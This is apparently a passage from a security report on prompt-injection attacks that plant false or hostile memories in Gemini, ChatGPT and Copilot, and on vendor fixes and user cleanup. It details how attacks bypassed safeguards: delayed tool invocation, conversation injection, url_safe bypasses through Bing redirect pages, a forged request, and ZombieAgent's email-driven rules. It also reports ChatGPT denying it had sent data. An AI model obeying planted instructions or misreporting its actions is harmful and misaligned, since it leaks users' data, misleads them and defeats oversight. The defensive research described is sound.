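The safeguard was older than Saved info. Rehberger found it in November 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes how outside text, for example in an image, could make the assistant call its flight, hotel and YouTube extensions, but not the Workspace extension, which gave access to the user's email and documents.

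But the block lasted only for the turn in which the outside text arrived. Rehberger wrote an email that instructed the assistant to search the user's files at the next request. He then asked the assistant to retrieve the email, which brought the instruction into the chat. When he sent his next message, the assistant opened a document about cats and printed its contents. This technique is called delayed tool invocation. Rehberger later tried it on ChatGPT, with less reliable results.

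Rehberger reported the bypass to Google that November. The harm was limited at the time because Google had blocked the use of images to send data out and the extensions could not change anything. He warned that an extension that could write data would make the technique much more serious. Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue.

The Saved info feature then gave Gemini a memory it could write to. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* demonstrates an attack in which the user uploads a document and asks for a summary. Most of the document is ordinary text about Albert Einstein, but hidden instructions make Gemini add a sentence to its summary telling itself to save certain facts if the user gives one of a few common replies. They also make Gemini close the summary by asking whether the user would like to learn more about Einstein.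 When the user answers yes, Gemini calls the memory tool.

Gemini saved that the user's nickname was Wunderwuzzi, that he was 102 years old, that he liked ice cream and cookies, and that he thought the earth was flat. Rehberger then asked Gemini how old he was, to confirm that the false entries affected its answers.

The user had agreed only to hear more about Einstein. Rehberger's list of trigger replies even included "no", so turning down the offer could have counted as a request to save the entries. The safeguard detected nothing wrong because the tool call came directly after a message from the user, in the turn after the document arrived.

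An attentive user could have caught the attack, because the planted sentence was visible in the middle of the summary. Rehberger calls it partly a phishing attack because it depends on the user continuing the conversation, which he thinks is not difficult to arrange. He also expects hidden instructions to become harder to spot as models write longer replies. As he did for ChatGPT, he recommended that the user confirm any sensitive tool call once a chat contains outside text.

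### Google's rating and Rehberger's objection

Rehberger reported the memory attack in December 2024, more than a year after reporting the technique behind it, and published it in February 2025. According to Embrace The Red, Google assessed it as an abuse-related risk with "low likelihood and low impact". In its ticket, Google said the product team might still fix the problem but did not promise a fix. Rehberger said he would amend his post if there was an update, and the post contains no such amendment. OpenAI had similarly declined to treat his first ChatGPT report as a security vulnerability.

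Rehberger conceded that such attacks might be infrequent, but he objected to the impact rating because a false memory can influence a person's later conversations and decisions, even if few people ever have one. A false entry about an allergy, for instance, could do far more harm than one about ice cream.

In early 2025, Google's rating was defensible as an average over all users. Only subscribers had the feature, an attack required the user to open a hostile document and then reply, and Gemini showed a notice when it saved something. No victims were known. *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classifies the case as a hazard because researchers had demonstrated the attack only under controlled conditions.

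In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) also rated planted false information in Gemini as a low risk, although they considered the attack very likely. Their likelihood score is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. By their description, an attack through a shared file scores 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge of the target, 3 for preparation time and 2 for the user's involvement. The average is 2.5, and any score of 2.4 or higher counts as very likely.

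The overall rating was low because the paper's summary table gives the impact as negligible. In the text, however, the impact is described as minor, because false information can affect a user's mental wellbeing. A very likely attack with a minor impact is a medium risk in the paper's risk matrix, so the low rating is doubtful even by the paper's own method.

Google and Nassi and colleagues may disagree less about likelihood than it seems. The researchers measured how easy the attack is, while Google may have estimated how often anyone would attempt it, though it has not published its reasoning. The researchers' impact scale covers money, safety, privacy and disruption to daily life, but it does not score how long a false entry lasts or how many answers it affects, which are the effects that concerned Rehberger.

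### What Google changed

Google was more responsive when saved information could leak. In April 2025, the security company Tenable reported that an injected instruction could make Gemini's browsing tool send a user's saved info and location to an outside server. According to Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, Google first classified this as an "Abuse Risk", much as it had classified Rehberger's report, but it later paid a bounty. It fixed the leak about nine weeks after the report.

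According to Tenable, the fix prevented indirect prompt injections from sending data out through browsing. This protected saved info from theft but did not check whether the entries were true. Tenable does not report whether the fix would also stop a planted entry from sending data if the entry contained an instruction to do so.

Nassi and colleagues had approached Google in February 2025, the month Rehberger published. They used calendar invitations, emails and shared documents to attack Gemini, and several of their attacks relied on delayed tool invocation. One bore out Rehberger's 2023 warning about tools that can change things. The user asked about upcoming events and then thanked Gemini, which responded by opening the windows in the user's apartment.

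They did not repeat the memory attack, because Rehberger had already demonstrated it, but they proposed defences against it. One would bar Gemini from updating Saved info after using a tool that brings in outside data. To stop delayed tool invocation, the rule would have to last for the rest of the chat. If it expired at the end of the turn, it would have the same gap as Google's existing safeguard.

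Another proposal was to work out what Gemini would do with and without the outside data, and to ask the user to confirm if the results differ. Without the Einstein document, the user's "yes" would not have saved anything about a flat earth, so Gemini would have asked before saving that. With these and other defences in place, the researchers' likelihood scores averaged 1.17, just inside the "unlikely" range, which ends at 1.2, and they rated the remaining risk very low.

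That rating applies only to new attacks. Nassi and colleagues also recommended that assistants tell users what actions the assistants have taken and offer a way to reverse them. This is the part of their advice closest to cleanup, but they left it out of the calculation because it does not prevent the initial attack.

Google set out its own defences in June 2025, a month after Google DeepMind (2025) described an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists five protections besides training the model itself:

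- classifiers that detect malicious instructions in material such as emails and files and filter them out
- added text reminding the model to stick to the user's task
- blocking of external images and removal of suspicious links
- confirmation by the user before certain risky actions
- a notice to the user when a defence has stopped something

The classifiers could have removed the instructions from the Einstein document before Gemini wrote the summary. Confirmation could have helped at the next turn, if Google required it for saving a memory. Google gives deleting a calendar event as an example of an action that may need confirmation, but does not mention memory.

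In the response that Nassi and colleagues printed with their paper, Google described confirmations for risky operations involving Workspace data, actions across apps, and control of devices. Saving a note in Gemini does not clearly fall into any of these categories. Google also tested its defences by rerunning the paper's prompts and scenarios, with many variations. Since the paper had no memory prompt of its own, these tests may not have covered saved info.

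In 2026, Google described a more systematic process in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. Gavish (2026) wrote there that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, reproduces them, and generates variants to train its defences. This process ought to have picked up Rehberger's published attack.

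Gavish also describes fixed rules on which tools Gemini may use together, and says Google can change these rules quickly from one central system. Such a rule could keep the memory tool from running in any chat that contains outside text, but Gavish does not say whether Google has a rule that does this.

Google measures a defence by simulating attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with and without it, so false entries that Gemini saved before the defence existed do not affect the result. Google does not report in any of these statements that it searched accounts for planted memories, rechecked saved entries or warned people who might have them. Anyone who picked up a false entry in early 2025 would therefore have kept it until they deleted it themselves.

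### Deleting an entry in early 2025

Gemini made the first step of cleanup easy by showing a clear notice, with a link to the saved-info page, when it used the memory tool. A user who followed the link after the Einstein chat would have found the false entries and could have deleted them. Rehberger repeated his advice to review stored memories regularly.

Deleting the entries left the planted sentence in the conversation, where another "yes" could presumably have saved them again, so it made sense to abandon that chat too. A user who missed the notice could find the entries only by checking the list.

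### Past chats and other apps become sources

In August 2025, Google began replacing the Saved info page with one called Personal context. 9to5Google (2025) reported that users could still save information and that a new setting, on by default, let Gemini draw on past chats. The updated help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, gives the same steps for deleting an entry. It no longer lists a subscription as a requirement, so the feature seems to have become available to any adult signed in to a personal account. If so, Google based its low rating for likelihood on a smaller audience than the feature later had.

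With the Past chats setting, a false detail could remain in old conversations as well as in saved entries. If the user in Rehberger's demonstration deleted the saved entries but kept the conversation, the false facts would still be in the summary. Rehberger ran his test before this setting existed, so it does not show whether Gemini would have picked them up again.

In January 2026, Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini also use information from Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced it as a test for paying subscribers in the United States, with the app connections off by default. Gemini is meant to explain which source it used, and the user can ask if it does not. Gemini Live, the spoken version, could not use saved info in 2024. By June 2026, according to 9to5Google (2026), it could use memories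 of past chats and information from some connected apps.

With these sources connected, an attacker might not need hidden instructions. Venkatachary (2026) acknowledges in *Building Personal Intelligence* that the model often treats a record of a transaction as a completed purchase, and can take a receipt for a gift as evidence of the user's own taste. A fake order confirmation for Brand X headphones might therefore lead Gemini to infer that the user likes that brand, if the email got past Gmail's filters. Google does not discuss this possibility. Because Gemini makes the same mistakes without an attacker, a planted preference is harder to recognise.

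A March 2026 version of Google's help page on Personal Intelligence tells users who want Gemini to forget something to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app it came from. If they do only one of these, Gemini may still find the information in an old chat or in the connected app.

The user could disconnect Gmail to keep the fake order confirmation from Gemini, but this would also disconnect Calendar and Drive, because a single switch controls all of Google Workspace. The user could delete the email instead. Google warns that Gemini may take days to reflect a change in a connected app, so a recommendation for Brand X the next morning would not prove that the deletion had failed.

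Deleting chats can also destroy evidence. Google says users can look through their earlier prompts in Gemini Apps Activity. This may help them find the conversation in which a false detail first appeared. Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* warns that deleting a chat from the recent list also deletes its activity record. Users who want to trace how the detail got in can copy the relevant messages first.

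Telling Gemini it is wrong takes less effort but is less reliable. Venkatachary admits that the model sometimes misses corrections, especially vague ones. In his example, a user says they don't usually eat steak, and Gemini suggests a steakhouse a week later.

### The Memory summary of November 2026

In November 2026, Google began rolling out a single page that shows what Gemini remembers about a user. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) says the page sorts details into categories such as work, relationships and interests. Users can edit or remove details and view a history of changes. Officially, only adults in the United States with a paid Google AI plan can use it, but Keverenge also found it working in a browser on a free account outside the country. Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page* (2026) reported that, at about the same time, Google issued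 new cautions about connecting Gmail and Drive.

The history could help users spot a planted memory if it shows changes they do not recognise. Keverenge does not report whether it also shows where each detail came from.

*How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) describes a test of the deletion controls. Ellis had asked Gemini in Afrikaans to remember that she had two cats, and the detail appeared in the summary in English. She then typed a request to remove it. Afterwards Gemini could no longer tell her how many cats she had, but it remembered that she had changed something about cats in her summary.

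So the removal worked, but it left a trace. The translation matters because if Gemini rewords what it stores, the summary may not preserve the wording of a planted entry. In the 2024 cases, that wording was often the best clue that something was wrong.

Ellis found no single command that deletes all of Gemini's memory. To clear everything, users have to turn off Memory, delete their chats and turn off the Keep activity setting. Google's Privacy Hub, which the company updated on 26 October 2026, also has separate questions about Keep activity, the Memory summary, past chats and managing what Gemini remembers.

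Google is also working on a separate list of things users have explicitly asked Gemini to remember. In October, Oberoi and AssembleDebug found an unfinished version named "Remembered items" (*Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember*, 2026). It would bring back something like the 2024 list, which was easier to check than a summary. But delayed tool invocation makes an outsider's instruction look like the user's own request, so a memory planted that way could appear on the new list as something the user had asked Gemini to save.

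## 2025: new leaks through ChatGPT's memory, and what the fixes reached

OpenAI's September 2024 fix kept planted memories from sending chats to an outsider, but only when url_safe, its check on web addresses, recognised the address as hostile. Rehberger found a way past the check within weeks. The security company Tenable found another and, according to its *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025), reported it to OpenAI on 10 December 2024. By the end of the month, Tenable had also reported a new way to plant memories.

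### How a model without access to memory caused ChatGPT to write one

Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) explains that ChatGPT uses a separate language model to read web pages. This model identifies itself as SearchGPT and has no access to the user's memories or conversation. Tenable demonstrated the separation on an account with a saved instruction to use emojis in replies, which SearchGPT did not follow.

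A hostile page can still affect the write step. It reaches only SearchGPT, which knows nothing about the user, but SearchGPT's report becomes part of the ChatGPT conversation. Tenable set up a page that made SearchGPT end its report with instructions for ChatGPT. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT reread the conversation and followed those instructions because they appeared on its own side of the chat. Tenable calls this conversation injection. The same method made ChatGPT save a memory, and the "Memory updated" notice appeared as usual.

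The memory recorded an instruction, as if it were the user's wish, to send private information out in every response. Tenable used Bing to get the data past the url_safe check. The check accepted every address at bing.com, and Bing's search results use fixed bing.com links that redirect to the sites listed. An attacker can't add a user's data to a fixed link, so Tenable had Bing index one page for each letter of the alphabet, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by loading the links in order. Rehberger had leaked the word "hi" in much the same way a year earlier.

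A suspicious user would have found little evidence of the attack. A display bug on the ChatGPT website let Tenable hide the instructions in SearchGPT's report, although they reappeared if the user copied the reply and pasted it elsewhere. One of Tenable's test sites showed its instructions only to SearchGPT, so a user who opened it in a browser would have seen an ordinary page. Tenable also put instructions in the comments under its own test blogs, and on a real blog the owner might delete such a comment before anyone investigated. The hidden instructions remain in the conversation and could plant the memory again, so anyone cleaning up after this attack should also abandon that conversation, as with Gemini.

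### What still worked on GPT-5

In November 2025 Tenable published seven weaknesses and techniques. Three were ways to get instructions into a chat: through a blog comment, a search result, or a link that submitted a prompt when the user clicked it. The other four were the Bing bypass, conversation injection, the display bug and the planting of memories.

Tenable did most of the research on GPT-4o and then checked some of it on the newer GPT-5. It combined the techniques in four demonstrations and showed three of them working on GPT-5:

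- a phishing link added to a blog summary
- a leak of private data set off by a blog comment
- a manipulated answer to an innocent search question

Tenable showed the fourth, the planted memory, only on GPT-4o. The leak it relied on still worked on GPT-5 within a single conversation, but Tenable did not show GPT-5 saving such a memory or acting on one already in the account. Users could still choose GPT-4o at the time, and a memory saved with one model would presumably have been available to the other.

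SecurityWeek's *Researchers Hack ChatGPT Memories and Web Search Features* reported that OpenAI had patched some of the flaws, but it is hard to tell which. Neither Tenable's advisory on the url_safe bypass nor its *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) lists a fix. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* is the most relevant advisory for cleanup, and in early December 2026 it still described memory planting as unpatched.

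That is weak evidence about ChatGPT today, because the advisory's timeline ends on 16 March 2025. By then OpenAI had directed Tenable three times to its bug bounty platform, which Tenable said it could not use. Tenable emailed its full report on 30 December and asked for a status update six times between January and March, but recorded no answer. OpenAI may have fixed the flaw later without Tenable updating the page. Tenable does not date its GPT-5 tests, so they may have come before OpenAI strengthened url_safe around August 2025, the month it released GPT-5.

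Only Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) lists a solution. It covers the link that submitted a prompt automatically. OpenAI announced on 30 April 2025 that all users had the fix, but six days later Tenable found the problem persisted. OpenAI reported a second fix in July.

### A forged request in the Atlas browser

In October 2025, the security company LayerX reported a way to write to ChatGPT's memory using cross-site request forgery, an old type of attack on websites. When a user who is logged in to ChatGPT clicks a link to a hostile page, the page makes the browser send a request to ChatGPT. The browser attaches the user's login, so ChatGPT treats the request as the user's own. According to LayerX, the forged request put hidden instructions into memory.

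LayerX presented this as the first vulnerability in Atlas, OpenAI's new browser, but found that it affected ChatGPT users in any browser. Atlas users were more exposed because Atlas logs them in to ChatGPT by default and blocked few malicious pages. In LayerX's test, Atlas stopped 6 of 103 malicious pages (about 6%), while Chrome stopped 47% and Edge 53%. These figures don't measure how often a page would succeed in planting a memory.

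OpenAI's July fix for Tenable's link used a browser header that shows whether a request came from another site, which is also a common defence against forged requests. LayerX withheld the technical details, so it is unclear whether the company had found a gap in that protection or a different route. LayerX did not mention a fix in its report.

In LayerX's demonstration, a user with a planted memory asked ChatGPT for help with a program. ChatGPT wrote a script that would fetch more code from an outside server when the user ran it. ChatGPT added a warning, but LayerX considered it easy to miss. A check on the addresses ChatGPT opens could not prevent this, because the connection would come from the user's computer. Besides deleting the memory, the user would have to review any code ChatGPT had written since the memory was planted, and LayerX does not offer a way to find out when that was.

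### Limits on what a memory may trigger

OpenAI also restricted what ChatGPT could do with memories already in an account. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, a mode in which ChatGPT operates a browser and other tools for the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company disabled memory in this mode at launch so that attackers could not use injected instructions to steal data from it, and that it might revisit the decision. A memory planted in 2024 would therefore have had no influence on the agent, even if nobody had noticed it, but it would still have affected the user's ordinary chats.

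Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes two further restrictions that OpenAI had introduced for ordinary chats by late 2025. ChatGPT could not use memory in the same chat as a connected app such as Gmail. Malicious instructions in a memory also could not make ChatGPT open an outsider's link.

The restriction on apps mainly helped by keeping a hostile email from planting a memory. The restriction on links also applied to memories already stored. For example, Rehberger's October 2024 memory made ChatGPT fetch instructions from a page on GitHub. The entry would have stayed in the account, but ChatGPT should have refused to open the page. No one has published a test of this on an entry that old.

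Like the 2024 image check, the restriction on links could make an old entry harmless without anyone having to find it. But the entry would still be there if someone bypassed the restriction or OpenAI lifted it.

### ZombieAgent: the same steps in a different order

Radware, a security company, got around both restrictions. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using memory after an app, but ChatGPT could still use memory first and then an app. The ban on writing memories did not cover files that the user shared with ChatGPT, so Radware planted its memories through a file.

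The file made ChatGPT save two standing rules. The first was to look for an email with a certain subject line whenever the user sent a message, and to carry out the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user shared. The attacker's instructions and links were in that email, in the user's own inbox, so ChatGPT did not need to open an outside link from memory. OpenAI had also stopped ChatGPT from adding data to a web address, so the email included a ready-made address for every letter and digit, similar to what Tenable had done with Bing.

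From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering, including in new chats. Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and three days later it sent a version that it said worked every time. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* gives the same date for the fix.

The rule about sensitive information creates extra work for anyone cleaning up. A user might delete both rules but keep the entries ChatGPT saved because of them. Those entries would be true and familiar to the user, so they would not look like the result of an attack. But they would leave the user's most sensitive details collected in memory, where a later leak could expose them.

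Radware also altered a medical history stored in memory, which made ChatGPT give harmful and misleading medical advice. Once the false details were in the account, the attack didn't need an app, a link or any other way to send data out. Neither of OpenAI's restrictions would have stopped ChatGPT from using those details.

An altered entry is also harder to repair than an added one. Deleting the Brand X preference from the headphone example restores the original memory list. But if an attacker changes the name of a drug the user is allergic to, deleting the entry does not bring back the right name. The user has to remember it or look it up, unless the account has version history for saved memories. Radware does not report how many details it changed or how easily a user would have noticed.

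### What the December fix did to stored rules

Neither Radware nor OpenAI has reported what happened to memories planted before 16 December, or whether OpenAI looked for any. Radware's timeline records only that OpenAI fixed the vulnerability, without explaining how. Suppose a user had shared a hostile file in October and the two rules were still in memory. What the fix did for this user depends on which step OpenAI changed:

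| What OpenAI may have blocked | Effect on the October rules |
|---|---|
| Saving memories because of a file | None; the rules would still work |
| Opening the ready-made addresses | ChatGPT could still read the email and follow other instructions in it |
| Using an app because of a memory | ChatGPT would no longer read the email, but might still save sensitive information |

OpenAI may have changed more than one of these. In every row, the rules stayed in the account, so the user still had to delete them.

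The best first step was to delete the memory. Deleting the attacker's email would have stopped the attack only until the attacker sent another with the same subject line. Disconnecting Gmail would have worked only while it stayed disconnected. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, disconnecting an app does not delete memories, so the rule could have started working again when the user reconnected Gmail.

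OpenAI's restriction on combining memory with apps is now looser than the one Radware described. According to the late August 2026 version of the same help page, ChatGPT can use existing memories alongside a connected app and, when permitted, save new ones. Only some apps, sensitive sources and research tasks block saving. The change makes ChatGPT more useful, since people who connect their email presumably want it to know something about them, but users can't count on the 2025 restriction to keep an old entry away from their apps. OpenAI may have replaced that restriction with protections it has not described.

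ChatGPT may also share relevant memories with the app, whose provider handles them under its own terms. If ChatGPT passed a false, planted preference to a shopping app, deleting the memory in ChatGPT might not remove the app's copy.

ChatGPT's "Always ask" permission setting could expose a rule like Radware's. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says that under this setting, ChatGPT requests approval before it reads from an app or takes an action. A planted rule to read an email at every message should therefore produce a request at every message, even when the user has only asked for a recipe. A user who has allowed all reading would probably see no such request.

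### Could an old entry work again?

After a fix closes the route a planted memory used, researchers may find a new one. Whether the old memory could use the new route depends on how much of the attack the memory itself contains.

The 2024 SpAIware memory contained the whole method, so it stopped working once the updated app blocked its image from loading. A new leak through a different tool would not help the attacker, because the memory contains no instruction to use that tool. The memory would work again only if the old route reopened, for example through a new app that lacks the check. This is possible, since OpenAI shipped its Mac and Android apps without it in 2024. In a 2026 post on Embrace The Red, Rehberger warned that some OpenAI developers might not know about the current protection or might fail to use it.

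Attackers can adapt more easily when a planted memory sends ChatGPT elsewhere for instructions. The GitHub memory and Radware's email rule don't specify how to steal data, so the attacker can supply a new method whenever OpenAI blocks an old one.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a newer route for leaking data, through the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet access from this environment but still allowed it to look up domain names. Check Point Research made it look up names that contained a user's encoded data, and received those lookups on its own server. ChatGPT showed no warning and, when asked, denied having sent anything. OpenAI, which had already found the problem internally, finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

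Check Point later found that code running for one ChatGPT user could leave messages in an internal service where code running for another user could read them, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026). OpenAI has since shut down that service. Both attacks started with instructions from a prompt the user pasted or a custom version of ChatGPT, not from a stored memory. In the later attack, the instructions could also come from a shared conversation.

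Radware's email rule shows how the two kinds of flaw could combine. If the rule was still in someone's account in January 2026, and OpenAI's December fix had blocked only the ready-made addresses, the attacker could have sent a new email with instructions for the domain-name route without changing the rule. If the fix had instead stopped memories from making ChatGPT read email, the new email would have had no effect.

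An old memory can also become more dangerous as ChatGPT gains access to more data. SpAIware leaked what the user typed after the memory was planted. By 2025, OpenAI was also giving ChatGPT material from past chats. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* shows how to leak that material by a route that Rehberger had reported in October 2024 and that was still open when he published. A memory planted in 2024 with a general instruction to fetch commands could therefore have given an attacker conversations that ChatGPT could not access at the time of planting.

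No one has publicly demonstrated a full revival, in which a planted memory stops working after a fix and later works again through a new route. Several studies have tested parts of the idea. Pulipaka and colleagues showed that a planted memory can lie dormant and then affect a later conversation. When the assistants in their study retrieved a planted memory, they took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. But no vendor had fixed anything between the planting and the use.

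*Zombie Agents*, a 2026 study of agents that update their own memory, found that shortening, summarising and ranking memories did not reliably remove malicious instructions. It recommends recording where each memory came from and checking any tool call that a memory has influenced. Checking tool calls would also help against old entries, because the check applies when ChatGPT acts on a memory.

The closest evidence comes from *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), which measured separately whether models stored an injected instruction and whether they later acted on it. Three models leaked nothing when the user asked them only to draft a message, but leaked data when asked to send one. A planted memory that appears harmless in one test may therefore still work in another. Newer OpenAI models were not consistently safer than older ones once an instruction was stored, so changing models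 might also activate a planted memory that previously had no effect. The paper suggests that one model could store an instruction and another act on it, but does not demonstrate this.

The study also compared six defences. Removing the tool that recalls memories was the only one that disrupted the attack consistently, and some models still got round it by searching the same stored material in another way. OpenAI's restriction on apps had a similar weakness because it covered one order of steps but not the other.

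It would not be difficult to test whether a planted memory could start working again after a fix, but researchers would have to plant it in a test account before the fix. Once they had confirmed that the fix stopped it from working, they could try it again whenever OpenAI released a new model or someone found a new way to send data out of ChatGPT. Until someone does this, it is safer to delete a stored instruction to fetch commands from a web page or an email, even if it currently does nothing.

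## Early 2026: memory planting in ordinary web links, and how hard it is to spot

Researchers planted all the memories described so far, as demonstrations. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies had begun trying to plant memories in people's AI assistants so that the assistants would recommend those companies. They put the request in a web link, usually behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI".

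### How the button works

Most major assistants accept links that contain a prompt. Clicking one opens the assistant with the prompt already in the input box, so a website can offer its readers a one-click summary. The companies used these links to ask the assistant both to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source, or as the place to go for a certain subject.

Microsoft says these prompts run automatically. ChatGPT may have been an exception, because OpenAI's July 2025 fix for the link Tenable reported was supposed to stop other websites from submitting prompts automatically. If the fix worked, a ChatGPT user would have had to press Enter, but someone who wants a summary would probably do that without reading the whole prompt.

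Defences against indirect prompt injection are of limited use here. In most of the earlier attacks, the instructions came from a page or file, and OpenAI trains its models to give such content less authority than the user. But the text in a link reaches the model as the user's own message, so even a model that obeyed only its user would save the memory.

The request stays in the chat in plain text, as a message the user never typed, which helps with cleanup. Someone who finds an unfamiliar company in their memory list can search their old chats for its name, provided they have not deleted the chat.

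### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft's researchers reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts written to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were instructions to remember whole passages of marketing copy.

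Microsoft traced the trend to free tools such as CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for adding these buttons to a website. Their makers advertise them as a way to build a presence in AI memory. In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, Schneier (2026) compares the practice to search-engine optimisation, which aims to rank websites higher in search results. He expects it to become big business too.

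Microsoft also compares memory planting to adware, software that keeps showing advertisements on a person's computer. For cleanup, this comparison is better than the one to search engine tricks. When a search engine stops rewarding a trick, results improve for everyone, but adware stays on each computer until somebody removes it, and a planted memory stays in each account the same way.

The figures cover only attempts, and 50 is the number of different prompts. Microsoft does not report how many people received or clicked the links, or how many assistants saved anything. Its only example of a successful case uses a website it invented to illustrate the method. Microsoft says that results varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

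Microsoft probably missed many companies, because it looked at email and the buttons are on websites. Its claim that the technique is already widespread is therefore plausible if it refers to attempts. Microsoft also warns readers that their assistant "may already be compromised", but its data do not show how likely that is.

Even a modest success rate could matter, since several of the prompts promoted health or financial sites. Microsoft adds that many of the websites had comment sections. An assistant that remembers a site as authoritative might also trust comments strangers post there, including hidden instructions. A memory planted for marketing would then make a more hostile attack easier.

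### Finding the people who clicked

Microsoft advises users to hover over AI links before clicking, check their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't remember creating. It also advises users who have clicked a questionable link to consider resetting the memory, which deletes genuine entries too.

Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references. This could reveal a planted memory if the assistant says it remembers the company as a trusted source. A convincing answer doesn't rule out a planted memory, though, because the memory may also influence the explanation and the choice of references.

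Microsoft published sample searches that companies' security teams can use to find these links in emails and Teams messages. The searches look for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". Companies with Safe Links, a Microsoft feature that checks links when people click them, can also list who clicked.

Suppose the search shows that an accountant clicked a link promoting a tax service. The security team still does not know whether the assistant saved the request, or whether the accountant has since deleted it. Someone has to check the accountant's memory list. If the accountant was using a private ChatGPT account, the company presumably cannot do this itself and has to ask the accountant to check.

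The search will also return harmless prompts, such as one shared by a colleague that contains the word "future", and it will miss promotional prompts that avoid all the listed words. The company may have no record of a click on a private phone.

The sample searches cover one week, and security teams can extend them to 30 days. Memories have no such time limit. If the accountant clicked on 10 January and the company first searched on 1 March, the click would not show up, but the entry could still be influencing tax advice. A search with no results therefore does not rule out entries planted more than a month earlier. Microsoft's own study covered a period twice as long. Microsoft notes that companies can apply the same method to other records, such as web proxy logs and browser histories. These will help find older clicks if the company has kept them for longer.

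A few months later, Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) described a partial solution for its own assistant. Microsoft 365 Copilot now records memory updates in an organisation's audit logs, where analysts can combine them with other data. If the accountant's click came a few seconds before a memory update, the company would have a much better reason to check the list. Microsoft does not say whether the log includes the text of the memory. Its stated goal is full tracing, from a memory's source to the answers it influenced.

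Copilot also checks whether an explicit request to save a memory fits what the user intended. This should help when the request is hidden in a document, but it may help less with a summary button, because the request then appears to come from the user.

### What real memory lists contain

ChatGPT saves nearly all memories without being asked, so Microsoft's advice to delete memories you do not remember creating is hard to apply. The evidence comes from people who donated their chat histories to researchers. Dash, Wu and colleagues found saved memories for 65 of 80 people, most of them living in Europe and the United States. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined about 1,200 donated histories from India, Brazil, Pakistan and elsewhere, and found memories in 766 of them. Zaman and Hoque also report 766 users with memories.

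| Analysis | Users with memories | Entries | Average per user | Saved without a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dash, Wu and colleagues | 65 | 2,050 | 32 | 96% |
| Garimella | 766 | 12,112 | 16 | 99.4% |
| Zaman and Hoque | 766 | 7,051 | 9 | 95.4% |

The second and third rows apparently describe the same donors, so they should not count as independent confirmation. Zaman and Hoque seem to have grouped entries by conversation, which may explain their lower total. The averages cover everything ChatGPT saved over the period, including entries that it or the user later replaced or deleted, so the list a user sees in settings may be shorter.

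Even so, a user with 16 entries who deleted everything they had not asked for would typically have at most one entry left. Microsoft presumably means entries whose content the user does not recognise. That is a better rule, but it requires the user to judge each entry by its content.

None of the three analyses looked for planted memories, and their methods would not have revealed one planted by a summary button. A prompt from one of the 31 companies Microsoft identified would normally contain a word such as "remember", so the keyword searches that two of the teams used would have counted the resulting memory among the few that the user had requested. GPT-4o would probably also have rated it as fully supported, since the chat contained a message asking for it.

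Garimella used GPT-5 to label the entries ChatGPT had saved and estimates that about 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. A typical entry records that the user wants concise replies or is learning a language. Names appeared in 14.6% of entries and locations in 4.2%. Another 5.8% identified someone other than the user, such as a spouse, child or colleague.

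Only 84 entries, or 0.7%, fell into the most sensitive group, which included addiction, trauma and financial distress. Garimella also found two entries with working credentials, including a database password from a student's homework. The analysis took a few hours, and Garimella calls it a first pass that still needs manual checking.

Dash, Wu and colleagues also examined the psychological content of memories. GPT-4o found something about the user's thoughts or feelings in 52% of entries, and human annotators agreed with 93% of its labels in a sample. Desires were by far the most common type, appearing in about 38% of all entries, and 63 of the 65 users had at least one. A planted brand preference would therefore look like one of the most ordinary entries in the list.

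An assistant can also save a preference the user never had, without any attack. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested how two AI agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored proposals the user had never acknowledged. Of the proposals they kept, the agents recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed information or facts about the user. If such an agent suggested Brand X headphones and the user ignored the suggestion, the agent might later remember Brand X as the user's choice. The user could not tell this entry from a planted one by reading it.

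### Whether people check

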